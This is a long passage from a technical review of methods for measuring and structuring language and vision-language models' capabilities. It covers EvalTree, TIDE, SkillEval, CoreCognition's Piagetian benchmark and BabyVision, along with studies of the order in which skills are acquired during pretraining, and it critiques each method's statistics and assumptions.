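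Prunty and colleagues extended the approach to office and other work. They wrote rubrics for 18 capabilities, including several kinds of memory, planning and social understanding, and had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rate 19,576 questions. They also asked 410 employees in six types of work to judge which capabilities matter most. Each employee chose five important activities from a list of 18, imagined building a robot helper for each one, and divided 100 points among the robot's five most essential capabilities.

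Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems and found larger differences between capabilities than between model families. The employees' answers suggested that different activities rely on a shared core of capabilities. The resulting suitability scores help an organisation choose what to pilot, but they don't predict success rates. The employees rated how important each capability is, not how much of it the job requires. They might give planning the same share of the 100 points for scheduling staff as for scheduling surgery, even if scheduling surgery requires far more planning.

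### Errors in the ratings

ADeLe depends on GPT-4o rating the questions correctly. On a sample that five people also rated, GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Some errors were large. For example, GPT-4o gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 4 for applied science, while people gave it a 0. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater barely changed the predictions, and even a small Llama model's ratings gave an AUC of 0.71 on new benchmarks.

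So the predictions don't depend on one rater's quirks. But raters may share a mistake, such as assuming that any question full of medical terms requires medical knowledge. The predictions could still be good, since those questions may be hard for other reasons, but the explanation of a model's failures would be wrong.

Some abilities are also harder to rate than others. In the workplace study, GPT-4o's and Gemini's ratings hardly agreed on attention and self-control, or on remembering to do things later, so Prunty and colleagues dropped both scales. Ratings on many of the remaining 16 scales tended to rise and fall together across questions, so the researchers merged them into eight. Merging can put two different abilities on one scale just because the benchmarks seldom require one without the other.

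### Scales from human psychology

Zhou and colleagues took most of the general abilities they measure from research on people, animals and AI. They wanted scales that people can understand, and they left out some human measures, such as processing speed, that reveal little about machines. Abilities that are separate in people may still not be separate in a language model, and a question that few people can answer may be easy for a model trained on the relevant textbook.

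Roughly, a question is at level 3 if a group of 1,000 people would very probably include someone who could answer it, and at level 4 if it would take a group of 10,000. On some scales, these levels based on people also match what models find hard. Models' success falls steeply as the demand for attention rises, but much less steeply as the demand for knowledge of social science does. Zhou and colleagues found no tendency for models to do worse at higher levels when spatial reasoning was the main demand. They think this is because their benchmarks contain few demanding spatial questions. It could also mean that the scale doesn't capture what makes such questions hard for models.

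A more direct test would be to rewrite a question to demand more of one ability and the same of all the others. If the scale is right, models with a low level of that ability should start to fail, while the rest should still succeed. ADeLe's existing questions are poorly suited to this because hardly any demand just one ability.

### Growing a tree from the questions

Another approach is to let a language model find the abilities in the questions, without a list from psychology. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, do this in four steps:

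1. A language model describes the skill that each question needs.
2. Another model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into groups with similar descriptions, then divides each group again, until every question has its own branch.
4. A language model names each branch by summarising the branches below it.

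The result is a tree of skills in which each lower branch is a narrower kind of the skill above it, not a prerequisite for it. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on a branch about counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% on one about analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

EvalTree counts a branch as a weakness if the model's accuracy there is significantly below a threshold set by the user. If the threshold is 60% and a model gets 20 out of 40 questions right, this is weak evidence, because a model whose true rate is 60% would do that badly about 13% of the time. With 100 out of 200, the probability is below 1%. The branches directly below must also be significantly below the threshold if they contain enough questions. Otherwise the algorithm goes further down, so that a model that is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic isn't reported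 as weak at "algebra".

Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the many tests a large tree requires. If a model's true accuracy were exactly at the threshold on every branch, 100 independent tests at the 5% level would flag about five branches. Users can set a lower threshold to compensate.

EvalTree identified weaknesses more precisely and completely than two earlier methods on MATH and on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Zeng and colleagues generated training questions for the weaknesses EvalTree found in a model on MATH. Training on these questions improved the model's accuracy 2.5 times as much as training on questions written for mathematical reasoning in general. This is evidence that the branches can guide training, but it doesn't show that each branch is a separate ability.

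### Growing a tree from what models get right

EvalTree groups questions with similar descriptions. But "adding two numbers" and "adding two very large numbers" are almost the same description, and a model may be able to do the first but not the second. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses models' results to decide how to divide the questions.

At each branch, a language model reads the questions and their correct answers and proposes several ways to sort them, such as by topic or type of reasoning. It doesn't see how any model performed. TIDE then chooses among the proposals with a formula that favours groupings that make each model's results more uniform within the new groups and the differences between models larger. The formula also penalises very uneven groups.

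Suppose one model gets 50 out of 100 questions right. Scoring each answer as 0 or 1 gives a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Sorting by topic puts 25 right and 25 wrong answers in each group, so the variance stays at 0.25 and the gain is zero. Sorting by the size of the numbers gives one group with 45 out of 50 right and another with 5 out of 50. The variance within each is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the gain is 0.16 and TIDE uses this split.

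Chen and colleagues tested TIDE on five models and four benchmarks. They took 3,000 questions from each benchmark, using half to build the tree and the other half to check it. They ranked each model's weak branches from worst to best on both halves. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 for TIDE and from −0.87 to 1.00 for EvalTree. TIDE didn't always find the deepest weaknesses. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, EvalTree's weak branches for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 12 points below the model's average, while TIDE's were only 1.4 points below. But the correlation between the two rankings of those EvalTree branches was only 0.10.

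TIDE also shows differences between models with similar overall scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are one point apart on MMLU-Pro. On a microeconomics branch, Claude scored 100% and GPT-5.4 scored 83.3%, but on contract law Claude scored 77.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 88.9%.

Those percentages would fit branches of 18 questions, in which case the microeconomics gap is three questions. If each of the three errors was equally likely to come from either model, GPT-5.4 would make all three one time in eight, and such gaps are easy to find among many branches. A difference between GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.4 on DROP, a benchmark of reading and calculation, is harder to dismiss as chance. Their overall scores were within a point of each other, but GPT-5.4 scored 41.2 points lower on calculations with large numbers.

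A tree built from results may also group questions for reasons other than a shared ability. The language model can propose splits by answer format or complexity, and if long questions are hard for every model, TIDE may choose a branch of long questions. Such a branch would still help a developer find failures, but not necessarily their cause.

### A table of questions and skills

In a tree, each question sits on one branch at each level, even if it requires several unrelated skills. Educational researchers have long handled this with a *Q-matrix*, a table with a row for each question and a column for each skill, with a 1 where the question requires the skill and a 0 elsewhere. A *cognitive diagnosis model* combines this table with test results to estimate each test-taker's mastery of each skill, much as *Beyond Scores* did with its 35 tags.

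Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, applied this method to 3,811 language models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. GPT-4o mini listed the skills that each question requires, producing 13,276 different phrases, and the researchers clustered these into 100 skills. They then trained a small neural network to predict each answer:

P(correct) = S(f(α × (θ − d) × q))

Here θ is the model's mastery of each skill, and d is the question's difficulty on each. The question's row in the table is q, so skills marked 0 drop out. The number α reflects how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, f combines the skills, and S turns the result into a probability. The network learns f from the data instead of using a preset compensatory or conjunctive rule, with the restriction that more mastery can never lower the predicted chance of success.

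Fixing the table in advance makes the profiles stable. When Arda and colleagues retrained the system, models' estimated mastery of a skill correlated at 0.96 between runs. For IRTNet, which learns its own dimensions, the correlation was about zero, and at most 0.43 after the researchers rotated the dimensions to match. But a wrong table would produce equally stable profiles. Three engineers checked 780 pairs of skills and questions, and for 83.6% of the pairs a majority agreed that the question needed the skill. They weren't asked whether any skills were missing from the table, so an unlisted skill could explain some failures.

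SkillEval's predictions for individual new questions were somewhat worse than IRTNet's, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.75. Arda and colleagues attribute this to SkillEval using only the skills listed for each question, which also makes its profiles readable. SkillEval was better than IRTNet at predicting a model's score on a whole benchmark. On MATH, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.98 for SkillEval and 0.85 for IRTNet. When SkillEval was used on a new model, 20 well-chosen questions gave about the same error in predicted benchmark scores as 100 random ones.

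### Inferring an order from leaderboard scores

SkillEval can show that two skills tend to occur in the same models, but not that one leads to the other. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin et al., 2025) uses the scores of more than 1,500 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard to try to infer which capabilities influence others. It explains the scores with three hidden factors and concludes that general problem solving influences instruction following, which in turn influences mathematical reasoning. If this is right, improving a model's instruction following would also improve its mathematical reasoning, but not the other way round.

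Correlations alone can't establish this direction, so the result depends on several assumptions. Each benchmark score must be a weighted sum of the hidden factors, with the same weights for every family of models. The factors must influence one another linearly and without loops. Whatever else affects one factor must be unrelated to whatever else affects the others. One obvious violation of this is that a better base model, the model a developer starts from, could improve all three factors at once, so Jin and colleagues control for the base model.

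Other common causes may remain. For example, developers who take care over instruction following may also add more mathematics to the training data, which would make their models good at both even if neither skill helped the other. The factor names are also people's interpretations of the patterns the method finds across benchmarks.

The factors could also change with the models in the sample. Zhou and colleagues compare two earlier studies of language models, from 2023 and 2024. One found three factors and the other found a single general factor, most likely because they sampled different models. ADeLe largely avoids this problem because it calculates each model's level from that model's answers alone. SkillEval and TIDE are more exposed, because one learns the difficulty of questions from all the models and the other uses their results to choose the branches.

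Even if Jin and colleagues' arrows are right, instruction following may not be a prerequisite for mathematics, because one skill can help with another without being necessary for it. A training experiment like the one for school skills could test the arrow from instruction following to mathematics. It would train one model only to follow instructions and another only on mathematics, then check whether only the first improves at both.

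## CoreCognition: children's order of development applied to vision-language models

Jin and colleagues had to infer an order of capabilities from test scores. Developmental psychologists already have such an order for children. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also holds for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models did better on abilities that children acquire late than on many that children acquire early.

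### Piaget's stages as a ladder

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided children's development into four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants learn through their senses and movements. They learn, for example, that a hidden toy still exists. The preoperational stage, from about two to seven, is a transition. In the concrete operational stage, from about seven, children can reverse and rearrange things in their heads, so they realise that pouring water into a wider glass doesn't change how much there is. In the formal operational stage, from about eleven or twelve, they can reason abstractly and hypothetically.

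Li and colleagues built CoreCognition, a benchmark of 1,503 questions on 12 abilities. They included no abilities for the preoperational stage because they treat it as a transition.

| Stage | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Boundary (where one object ends and the next begins), continuity (a partly hidden object is still one object), permanence (objects exist when out of sight), spatiality (where things are), perceptual constancy (a thing can look different without changing) |
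| Concrete operational | Intuitive physics (how things fall and move), perspective-taking (what someone else sees), conservation (quantities survive a change of shape), hierarchical relations (all roses are flowers, but not all flowers are roses) |
| Formal operational | Understanding intentions, mechanical reasoning, tool use |

Li and colleagues assume that earlier abilities are prerequisites for later ones, or nearly so. For example, they write that understanding what people intend largely depends on understanding their perspective, which children learn years earlier. The stages are only a rough guide to age, though. By their account, perspective-taking usually develops between three and six, before the concrete operational stage begins, and toddlers can use a spoon long before they are eleven.

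### Writing questions for one ability at a time

For each ability, the researchers devised five to ten example scenarios, drawing on classic experiments with children. In one scenario for permanence, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. Twelve annotators then produced many variations using photographs, videos and computer-generated scenes.

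Each question had to meet three conditions. A model without the ability being tested should choose a wrong answer, the question should require as few other abilities as possible, and nobody should be able to answer it from the text alone. Other annotators checked every question twice. Twenty people recruited online then answered the questions, and the researchers rechecked those that people consistently got wrong.

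Li and colleagues deliberately made the questions harder than those psychologists give to children, and they report no children's scores. The benchmark's order comes from research on children, but nobody has shown that children would master these questions in that order.

### Strong on late abilities, weak on early ones

The researchers tested 230 models, 205 of them open, with 11 prompts. They asked each question several times with the options rotated and calculated the share of correct answers, so that a model would not benefit from a habit such as choosing the first option.

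Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, later ran the benchmark on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, and calculated the expected score from random guessing. The table combines the results of the two studies, with percentages rounded.

| Ability | Guessing | Humans | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 39 | 86 | 87 | 84 |
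| Continuity | 26 | 79 | 63 | 69 |
| Permanence | 40 | 88 | 53 | 70 |
| Spatiality | 29 | 76 | 68 | 70 |
| Perceptual constancy | 50 | 91 | 81 | 93 |
| Intuitive physics | 48 | 92 | 59 | 76 |
| Perspective-taking | 40 | 92 | 43 | 80 |
| Conservation | 48 | 89 | 70 | 96 |
| Hierarchical relations | 30 | 72 | 58 | 84 |
| Understanding intentions | 27 | 82 | 85 | 85 |
| Mechanical reasoning | 37 | 88 | 78 | 83 |
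| Tool use | 22 | 92 | 97 | 100 |

GPT-4o scored 43% on perspective-taking and 97% on tool use, while people scored 92% on both. The difference is even larger than it looks, because a guesser would get 40% on perspective-taking. A common correction for guessing is

corrected score = (score − guessing) / (100% − guessing)

which gives GPT-4o about 5% on perspective-taking and 96% on tool use. People get 87% and 90%.

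Across all the models, scores on the formal operational abilities were significantly higher than on those of either earlier stage. The models don't simply reverse the children's order, though. GPT-4o averaged 71% on the sensorimotor abilities, 57% on the concrete operational ones and 87% on the formal operational ones, so its weakest stage was the middle one. OpenAI's o1 had the best overall average, at 74.9%, compared with 87.0% for people. (The text of the study states larger gaps, which don't match its own table.)

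Li and colleagues corrected for guessing differently, by dividing each score by the guessing rate. This exaggerates the pattern. A perfect model would get 4.5 on tool use and only 2.0 on perceptual constancy, because the tool-use questions have more options. But the uncorrected scores also rise towards the later stages, so the finding doesn't depend on this correction.

Some rows of the study's table look wrong. The table gives the open model InternVL3-78B 71% on perspective-taking and 34% on understanding intentions, whereas Cai and colleagues got 32% and 83% for a model of the same name. Several other models in the table have the same odd profile, so the researchers may have mixed up some columns for one batch of models. The two studies agree much better on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 29% and 28% on perspective-taking and has a profile similar to GPT-4o's.

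### Larger models and the wrong viewpoint

Larger models tended to do better on the late abilities. The gain with size was significantly smaller on seven of the nine sensorimotor and concrete operational abilities, and larger models did worse on perspective-taking.

Li and colleagues suspect that models answer from the camera's viewpoint, and do so more often as they get larger. If so, scores could fall even as vision improves. For example, a question might show a teapot from the front and ask what a person sitting behind it sees. A model with poor vision may guess and sometimes be right, while one that sees the teapot clearly but describes the front will always be wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 29%, well below the 40% expected from guessing, which suggests that it consistently makes this kind of mistake.

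### Correlations that seem to disagree

To test whether early abilities support later ones, Li and colleagues checked whether models that do well on the early abilities also do well on the later ones. Several late abilities correlated strongly with one another, some above 0.65. But permanence, spatiality and continuity correlated only weakly with most later abilities, and many correlations in the benchmark were below 0.4. They conclude that models lack the supporting structure that early abilities provide in people.

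The researchers then compared scores on the 12 abilities with scores on 26 public benchmarks and on nine higher-level abilities from SEED-Bench. All the abilities except perspective-taking and intuitive physics predicted most of these scores well, which the researchers take as support for the view that core abilities are essential to higher ones. Permanence was among the abilities that predicted them well, even though it hardly predicts the advanced abilities within CoreCognition.

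Both results could occur without any ability supporting another, since some models are better overall, perhaps because of better data or more training. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

Suppose this general quality correlates at 0.6 with both permanence and understanding intentions, and the two abilities have nothing else in common. Their correlation is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If general quality explains 75% of the variation in a public benchmark, it correlates with that benchmark at √0.75, or 0.87, so permanence predicts the benchmark at 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.52. Permanence, the earlier ability, therefore looks unrelated to understanding intentions, the later one, and fairly useful for predicting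 the benchmark, though it supports neither. If the 26 public benchmarks mostly measure the same general quality, they also provide much less evidence than 26 independent benchmarks would.

Correlations are a poor test of whether one ability is a prerequisite for another. An ability that nearly every model has will hardly correlate with anything, even if everything else requires it. As in the addition study, better evidence comes from cases where a model passes the later skill but fails the earlier one. GPT-4o, for example, scores 85% on understanding intentions but near chance on perspective-taking, which supposedly supports it. Either a model can understand intentions without taking another viewpoint, or at least one of the tests doesn't measure what its name suggests.

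### What a question about tools requires

The second possibility is easy to believe. Li and colleagues define tool use as the capacity to manipulate objects to achieve goals, but a model answering multiple-choice questions manipulates nothing. It may only need to recognise a screwdriver and recall text about screwdrivers. Many models, including some small ones, scored above 90%, and most commercial models outscored humans.

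The same applies to intentions. In the study's example, a person reaching for a cup probably wants a drink. A model can learn this from captions of similar pictures, without considering what the person can see.

The early abilities have the opposite problem, because the questions can be harder than the ability they test. A one-year-old who looks for a toy under a blanket shows some grasp of permanence, but following a ball through several swaps of identical cups also requires close attention and memory for positions. Comparing stages therefore mixes the order of the abilities with the difficulty of the questions, as comparing Bloom's levels did.

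### Concept hacking

Because a model can answer a question correctly without having the concept being tested, Li and colleagues used *concept hacking*, which pairs a question with an altered picture that reverses the correct answer. They made 45 such pairs and kept the wording and irrelevant details the same.

One picture shows a bridge running out to sea. The bridge looks narrower in the distance but has a constant width, and a model with perceptual constancy should answer that the width doesn't change. In an altered version of the picture, the bridge actually tapers. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures will get exactly one right.

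| Original picture | Altered picture | The researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has the concept |
| Right | Wrong | It relies on a shortcut |
| Wrong | Right | It lacks the concept and is right for the wrong reason |
| Wrong | Wrong | It lacks the concept |

Getting a single pair right proves little, because a model could have guessed. If both questions have two options, a guesser will get both right a quarter of the time, or in about 11 of the 45 pairs. The researchers therefore compared each model's accuracy on the two sets of pictures. People did about equally well on both, while almost no model did. Most models beat chance on both sets but fell short of people. One group did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered pictures, and another group did the reverse. The group that did well on the originals included many small, weak models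 but also GPT-4o, so even a large model with a good overall score can rely on shortcuts.

GPT-4o's answer about the tapering bridge shows a limit of the method. The answer correctly described perceptual constancy, explaining that converging lines make a bridge look narrower than it is, but applied it to a bridge that really does taper. The model may not have processed the image in enough detail, or it may have been unable to distinguish a real taper from the effect of distance. "Shortcut" is a fair description of an answer that ignores the picture, but the failure doesn't show that the model lacked the concept.

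More recent results show the same weakness. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that three small open models scored 35% to 37% on pictures that contradict common sense, compared with an average of about 80% on normal pictures. Closed models did better but still lost about 30%.

### Missing concepts and misread pictures

An evaluator can look for vision errors by giving a model the same task in pictures and in words. Haznitrama and colleagues did this with three tests that psychologists use on people. In their version of the spatial working memory test, a token is in one of several boxes, and the model opens them one at a time. When it finds the token, the token moves to a box that hasn't held it yet. The model can see its earlier moves, so it doesn't have to memorise them. The score is

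(tokens found / tokens to find) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

Across all three tests, the ten models did better with text than with images. GPT-5's score on one version of the box test rose from 0.63 with images to 0.99 when the researchers added text, although the text contained no new information about the boxes. People did about equally well on this test in either form.

The researchers also sorted the errors into two kinds. A *grounding failure* is a failure of basic skills such as reading the picture or following instructions. Examples include naming a box that doesn't exist or giving an answer nobody can interpret. A *cognitive failure* is a failure of the ability under test, such as reopening a box the model has already found empty. Weaker models made more grounding errors, and the best models' errors were more often cognitive.

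That distinction is not clear-cut, because a model that reopens an empty box may have misread the picture. Giving models the same information in words removes nearly all the errors. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models struggle to use information they already have, but misreading seems at least as likely.

CoreCognition could also present the cup-and-ball problem in words, describing each swap of the cups and asking where the ball is. A model that succeeds with the description but fails with the video has object permanence but can't track the ball visually. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their questions still require some language, counting and object recognition.

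The experiment with prompts also suggests that the models already had some of the knowledge. Describing the relevant concept before the question raised accuracy by more than 6%, the largest gain from any prompt. The description may have helped the models use that knowledge, though it could also have supplied part of the answer.

### BabyVision and newer models

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a later study of basic vision, did include children. Its benchmark has 388 questions that need little language or knowledge, on tasks such as following a line through a tangle, finding a shape's shadow or counting stacked blocks. At publication in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest of the models, at 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, while sixteen adults averaged 94.1%.

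Four groups of twenty children, aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, answered a shorter set of 20 questions. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds. All the children came from a single school population, so other children might score differently.

Many of the models' mistakes were clearly visual. In one puzzle, three lines connect pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini described the route of each line in words, switched to the wrong line where two crossed, and swapped the bins for the plastic cup and the apple core. Chen and colleagues think that models lose such details when turning a picture into something like a verbal description. This diagnosis is more specific than saying that the model lacks a concept, since Gemini evidently understood that each line leads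 to one bin.

The January scores are out of date. In July, the announcement of Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) included BabyVision results for models that could also run Python code. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9%, Kimi K3 85.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.2%. Part of the improvement may come from the code, because a program can enlarge a detail or trace a line pixel by pixel, so the comparison doesn't show how much the models' own vision improved. But a system with these tools can now answer most of the benchmark's questions correctly and score nearly as high as an adult.

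Models have also improved on CoreCognition. GPT-5, released in August 2025, averaged 84.4% in the tests by Cai and colleagues, 2.6 points below people. Its perspective-taking score of 80% was almost twice GPT-4o's, but people scored 92%. It scored higher than people on conservation and hierarchical relations, both concrete operational abilities.

The largest remaining gap was in permanence, at 18 points. The guessing rate and the spacing of the scores suggest that Cai and colleagues used only about 16 questions on permanence, so the gap would be about three questions. The gap in perspective-taking is better supported, and later evidence is consistent with it. In *Show, Don't Tell* (July 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61% on a set of spatial tasks and people scored 88%, with changes of viewpoint among the main difficulties. Nobody seems to have published CoreCognition scores for the strongest models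 of late 2026.

### Finished models and the order of learning

CoreCognition couldn't test the assumption about developmental order even with perfect questions, because it compares fully trained models. A model may have learned object permanence before tool use and still be worse at object permanence, just as many adults learned to draw before they learned to drive but now drive better than they draw. Comparing models of different sizes doesn't solve this, since a small model is not an earlier stage of a large one.

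GPT-4o's scores on tool use and perspective-taking do show, as UPBench's results did, that evaluators can't rely on an assumed order to skip tests.

Li and colleagues suggest teaching models core knowledge before the main training on large amounts of data. That would also allow a training experiment like the one for school skills, in which one model learns the early abilities first and another learns them last. Researchers who only want to know which abilities come first can save copies of one model as it trains and test each copy.

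## The order in which language models acquire skills during pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The developers of some open models publish *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at intervals during pretraining. Anyone can test these checkpoints and note when the model first passes each test. This is a direct test of the order assumption, unlike CoreCognition's comparison of finished models.

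The order in which a language model acquires skills doesn't show why it learned one before another. A model may learn skill A before skill B because B depends on A, because A is easier, or because A is more common in the training text.

### Frequency and help between skills

Models could learn skills in a fixed order just because some skills come up more often in training than others. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that models learn skills in separate units, or *quanta*, each either learned or not, and that they learn the most useful units first. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. No puzzle was part of another, but the most common one appeared 25 times as often as the tenth most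 common. The networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average error fell smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues compared language models of different sizes on real text and found that predictions for most tokens improved at several sizes rather than in a single jump. They take this as a sign that most predictions depend on several units.

Learning one skill may also help a model learn another. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, drew graphs with an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model needs no more data to learn B when half of the data is about A than when all of it is about B. This is close to Gagné's claim that having a lower skill makes a higher one easier to learn. For example, they trained one model only on writing questions in Spanish. A second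 model spent three-quarters of its training on writing questions in English and answering questions in both languages, and its error at writing Spanish questions was 4.1% lower.

The arrows can point in unexpected directions. In three-digit addition, a model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when it also practised the tens digit, even though the ones digit doesn't depend on the tens. Some ways of dividing up the data give no useful order. Chen and colleagues found arrows for 97% of the possible links when they grouped one dataset by type of instruction, but only 4% when they grouped legal texts by source. They also used the graphs to choose training data. In a later comparison, *Aioli* (2024), this method beat an equal mixture of the groups on five of six datasets and did worse on the sixth.

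Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine the two ideas in one approximate rule:

time to learn a skill ∝ (difficulty, given what the model already knows) / (how often the data requires the skill)

Suppose a composite task is three times as hard to learn from scratch as its component. A model learns the component first if the training data requires both equally often. But if the data requires the composite five times as often, the model learns the composite first, in 3/5 of the time it takes to learn the component.

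Minniti and colleagues produced this reversal in small networks. They built tasks in which the composite's answer combines the component's answer with one further calculation. When composites appeared 1.1 times as often as components, the networks learned the components first. When composites appeared five times as often, the networks learned most composites first on the same tasks. So a network can learn a component later than the composite designed to include it, because the network may learn to produce the composite's answer directly.

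### Tracking 91 tasks in ten models

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested whether larger models trained on ordinary text learn skills in the same order, which they call an *implicit curriculum*. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, making a noun plural, naming a country's capital or translating a word into French. They then chained simple operations into 38 composite tasks. In one, the model must give the "-ing" form of a verb in capitals, so the answer to "run" is "RUNNING".

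They tested open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families, on these tasks. (The study reports nine models, but its main comparison includes a tenth.) They used checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart over the first trillion tokens of pretraining. They counted a task as acquired at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy exceeded a fixed threshold, which was 80% for the main results.

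Every model first learned to copy and to answer simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to. Changing letter case came next, then plurals and verb forms, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. Harder tasks, such as multi-step arithmetic, came last.

Liu and colleagues compared each pair of models by rank correlation, which is 1 if two models acquire the tasks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The 45 correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Even models from different families, trained on different data, acquired the tasks in mostly the same order.

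### How much of the agreement is about order

Some of this agreement may come from tasks that no model learned. Liu and colleagues gave the same final position to every task that a model hadn't acquired by the end of training, so tasks that two models both fail count as agreement.

Tasks that two models both fail to learn can greatly increase the rank correlation between their learning orders. Suppose two models learn the same 60 of 90 tasks in unrelated orders, and neither learns the other 30. The 30 unlearned tasks tie for last place in both rankings, and the rank correlation is 0.69. If both models learn only the same 45 tasks, the correlation is 0.86. A high correlation can therefore arise because both models fail to learn the same tasks, even if they learn the rest in unrelated orders.

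The results under a different definition fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues also tried a relative threshold, which a model crosses when it reaches a set fraction of its own best score on the task. A model crosses this threshold at some point in training on any task where it ever scores above zero, so far fewer tasks tie for last. With this threshold, the mean correlation fell to about 0.5, and the lowest was 0.08.

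Liu and colleagues have another explanation. If a weak model never gets more than 10% on a task, it reaches 80% of its best score at 8% accuracy, which hardly counts as having the skill. They argue that a fixed threshold marks the point where the model can do the task. Both explanations could be right. Recalculating the correlations with only the tasks that both models acquired would show how much of the agreement reflects the order in which they acquired them.

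### Composites that came before their components

Liu and colleagues report 76 composite cases but don't explain how they got that number from 38 tasks. The composite emerged no earlier than either component in 54 cases, before one component in 19, and before both in 3.

The 54 include ties, and probably some composites that models never learned. Twelve of the 38 composite tasks require spelling a whole word backwards, and the models usually scored zero on such tasks throughout training. A composite that a model never learns can't be learned before its components, so it automatically fits the expected order.

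The inversions also need careful interpretation, because the simple tests don't always match what the composites require. All three cases in which models learned the composite before both components involve finding a first letter. The simple test of this skill uses a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", and expects "t", while the composites use the first letter of a single word. Models may have learned the simple test later because it is a somewhat different task.

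In other composite tasks, a model can skip a component. One task is to name the first letter of a word spelled backwards, which is the last letter of the original word. A model that can't reverse words can still answer correctly, so the assumption that every component is necessary fails, even though the designers included reversal as a component.

The mismatch can also make a model appear to learn a composite skill late. In the simple capitalisation test, the model capitalises one letter at a time, but "RUNNING" requires it to capitalise a whole word. If the model learns the composite later, this extra difficulty could be the reason.

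### Why a composite crosses the threshold later

Even with perfectly matched tests, a composite will usually cross a fixed threshold after its components. Suppose a task requires two components, a model succeeds at each independently with probability p, and combining them adds no difficulty. The model completes the whole task with probability p². To reach 80% on the whole task, it needs

p = √0.80 ≈ 0.894

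so each component must reach about 89% first.

| Each component | Whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 84% | 71% |
| 88% | 77% |
| 90% | 81% |

If the components improve by two percentage points per checkpoint, the composite crosses 80% five checkpoints after they do. With checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart, the delay is 100 billion tokens. A chart would appear to show the model acquiring two skills and learning to combine them much later, although it learned no new skill in between.

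Lowering the threshold to 50% widens the gap in accuracy, because each component must reach 71% before the composite crosses. A relative threshold also leaves a delay. If the components level off at 90%, the composite levels off at 81%. The components reach 80% of their best at 72%, but the composite reaches 80% of its best only when the components are at about 80%.

The delay disappears if a model fails both components on the same questions, as in the finance example. But the composite still can't come before its components if both are necessary and the tests use the same questions. The 54 cases in the expected order are therefore weak evidence of a curriculum, much as pupils who passed or failed both skills were weak evidence in Gagné's P statistic.

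A better test would compare the composite score with the product of the component scores at each checkpoint. If a model scores 90% on each of two components, independent errors would produce a composite score of about 81%, so a score near that gives no sign that the model still has to learn to combine them. If the composite score is 30%, the model lacks something beyond the component skills, and the checkpoint at which the composite score reaches the product is a better estimate of when the model learned to combine them.

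### Predicting a learning curve from inside the model

Liu and colleagues also found that tasks a model represents similarly tend to have similar learning curves. They averaged the model's internal activations over prompts it answered correctly to get one vector, or list of numbers, per task. They then hid the learning curve of one composite task and predicted it from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. They repeated this for 26 composite tasks, leaving out those whose scores barely changed.

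The predictions were fairly good when they drew on all the other tasks. Averaged over the composites, the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves was 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. The average error was 7 to 20 percentage points of accuracy.

When the predictions used only the simple tasks, their error rose for every model, by an average of 13.5 points. The squared correlation fell much less, and for the largest model it rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, even as the average error grew from 10 to 24 points. The two measures can diverge because correlation doesn't change when every prediction is too high or too low by the same amount. If a model's actual scores are 20%, 40% and 60% and the predictions are 40%, 60% and 80%, the squared correlation is 1, but every prediction is 20 points too high. Scores on the simple tasks therefore often indicate when a model will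 improve on a composite task, but not how well it will do.

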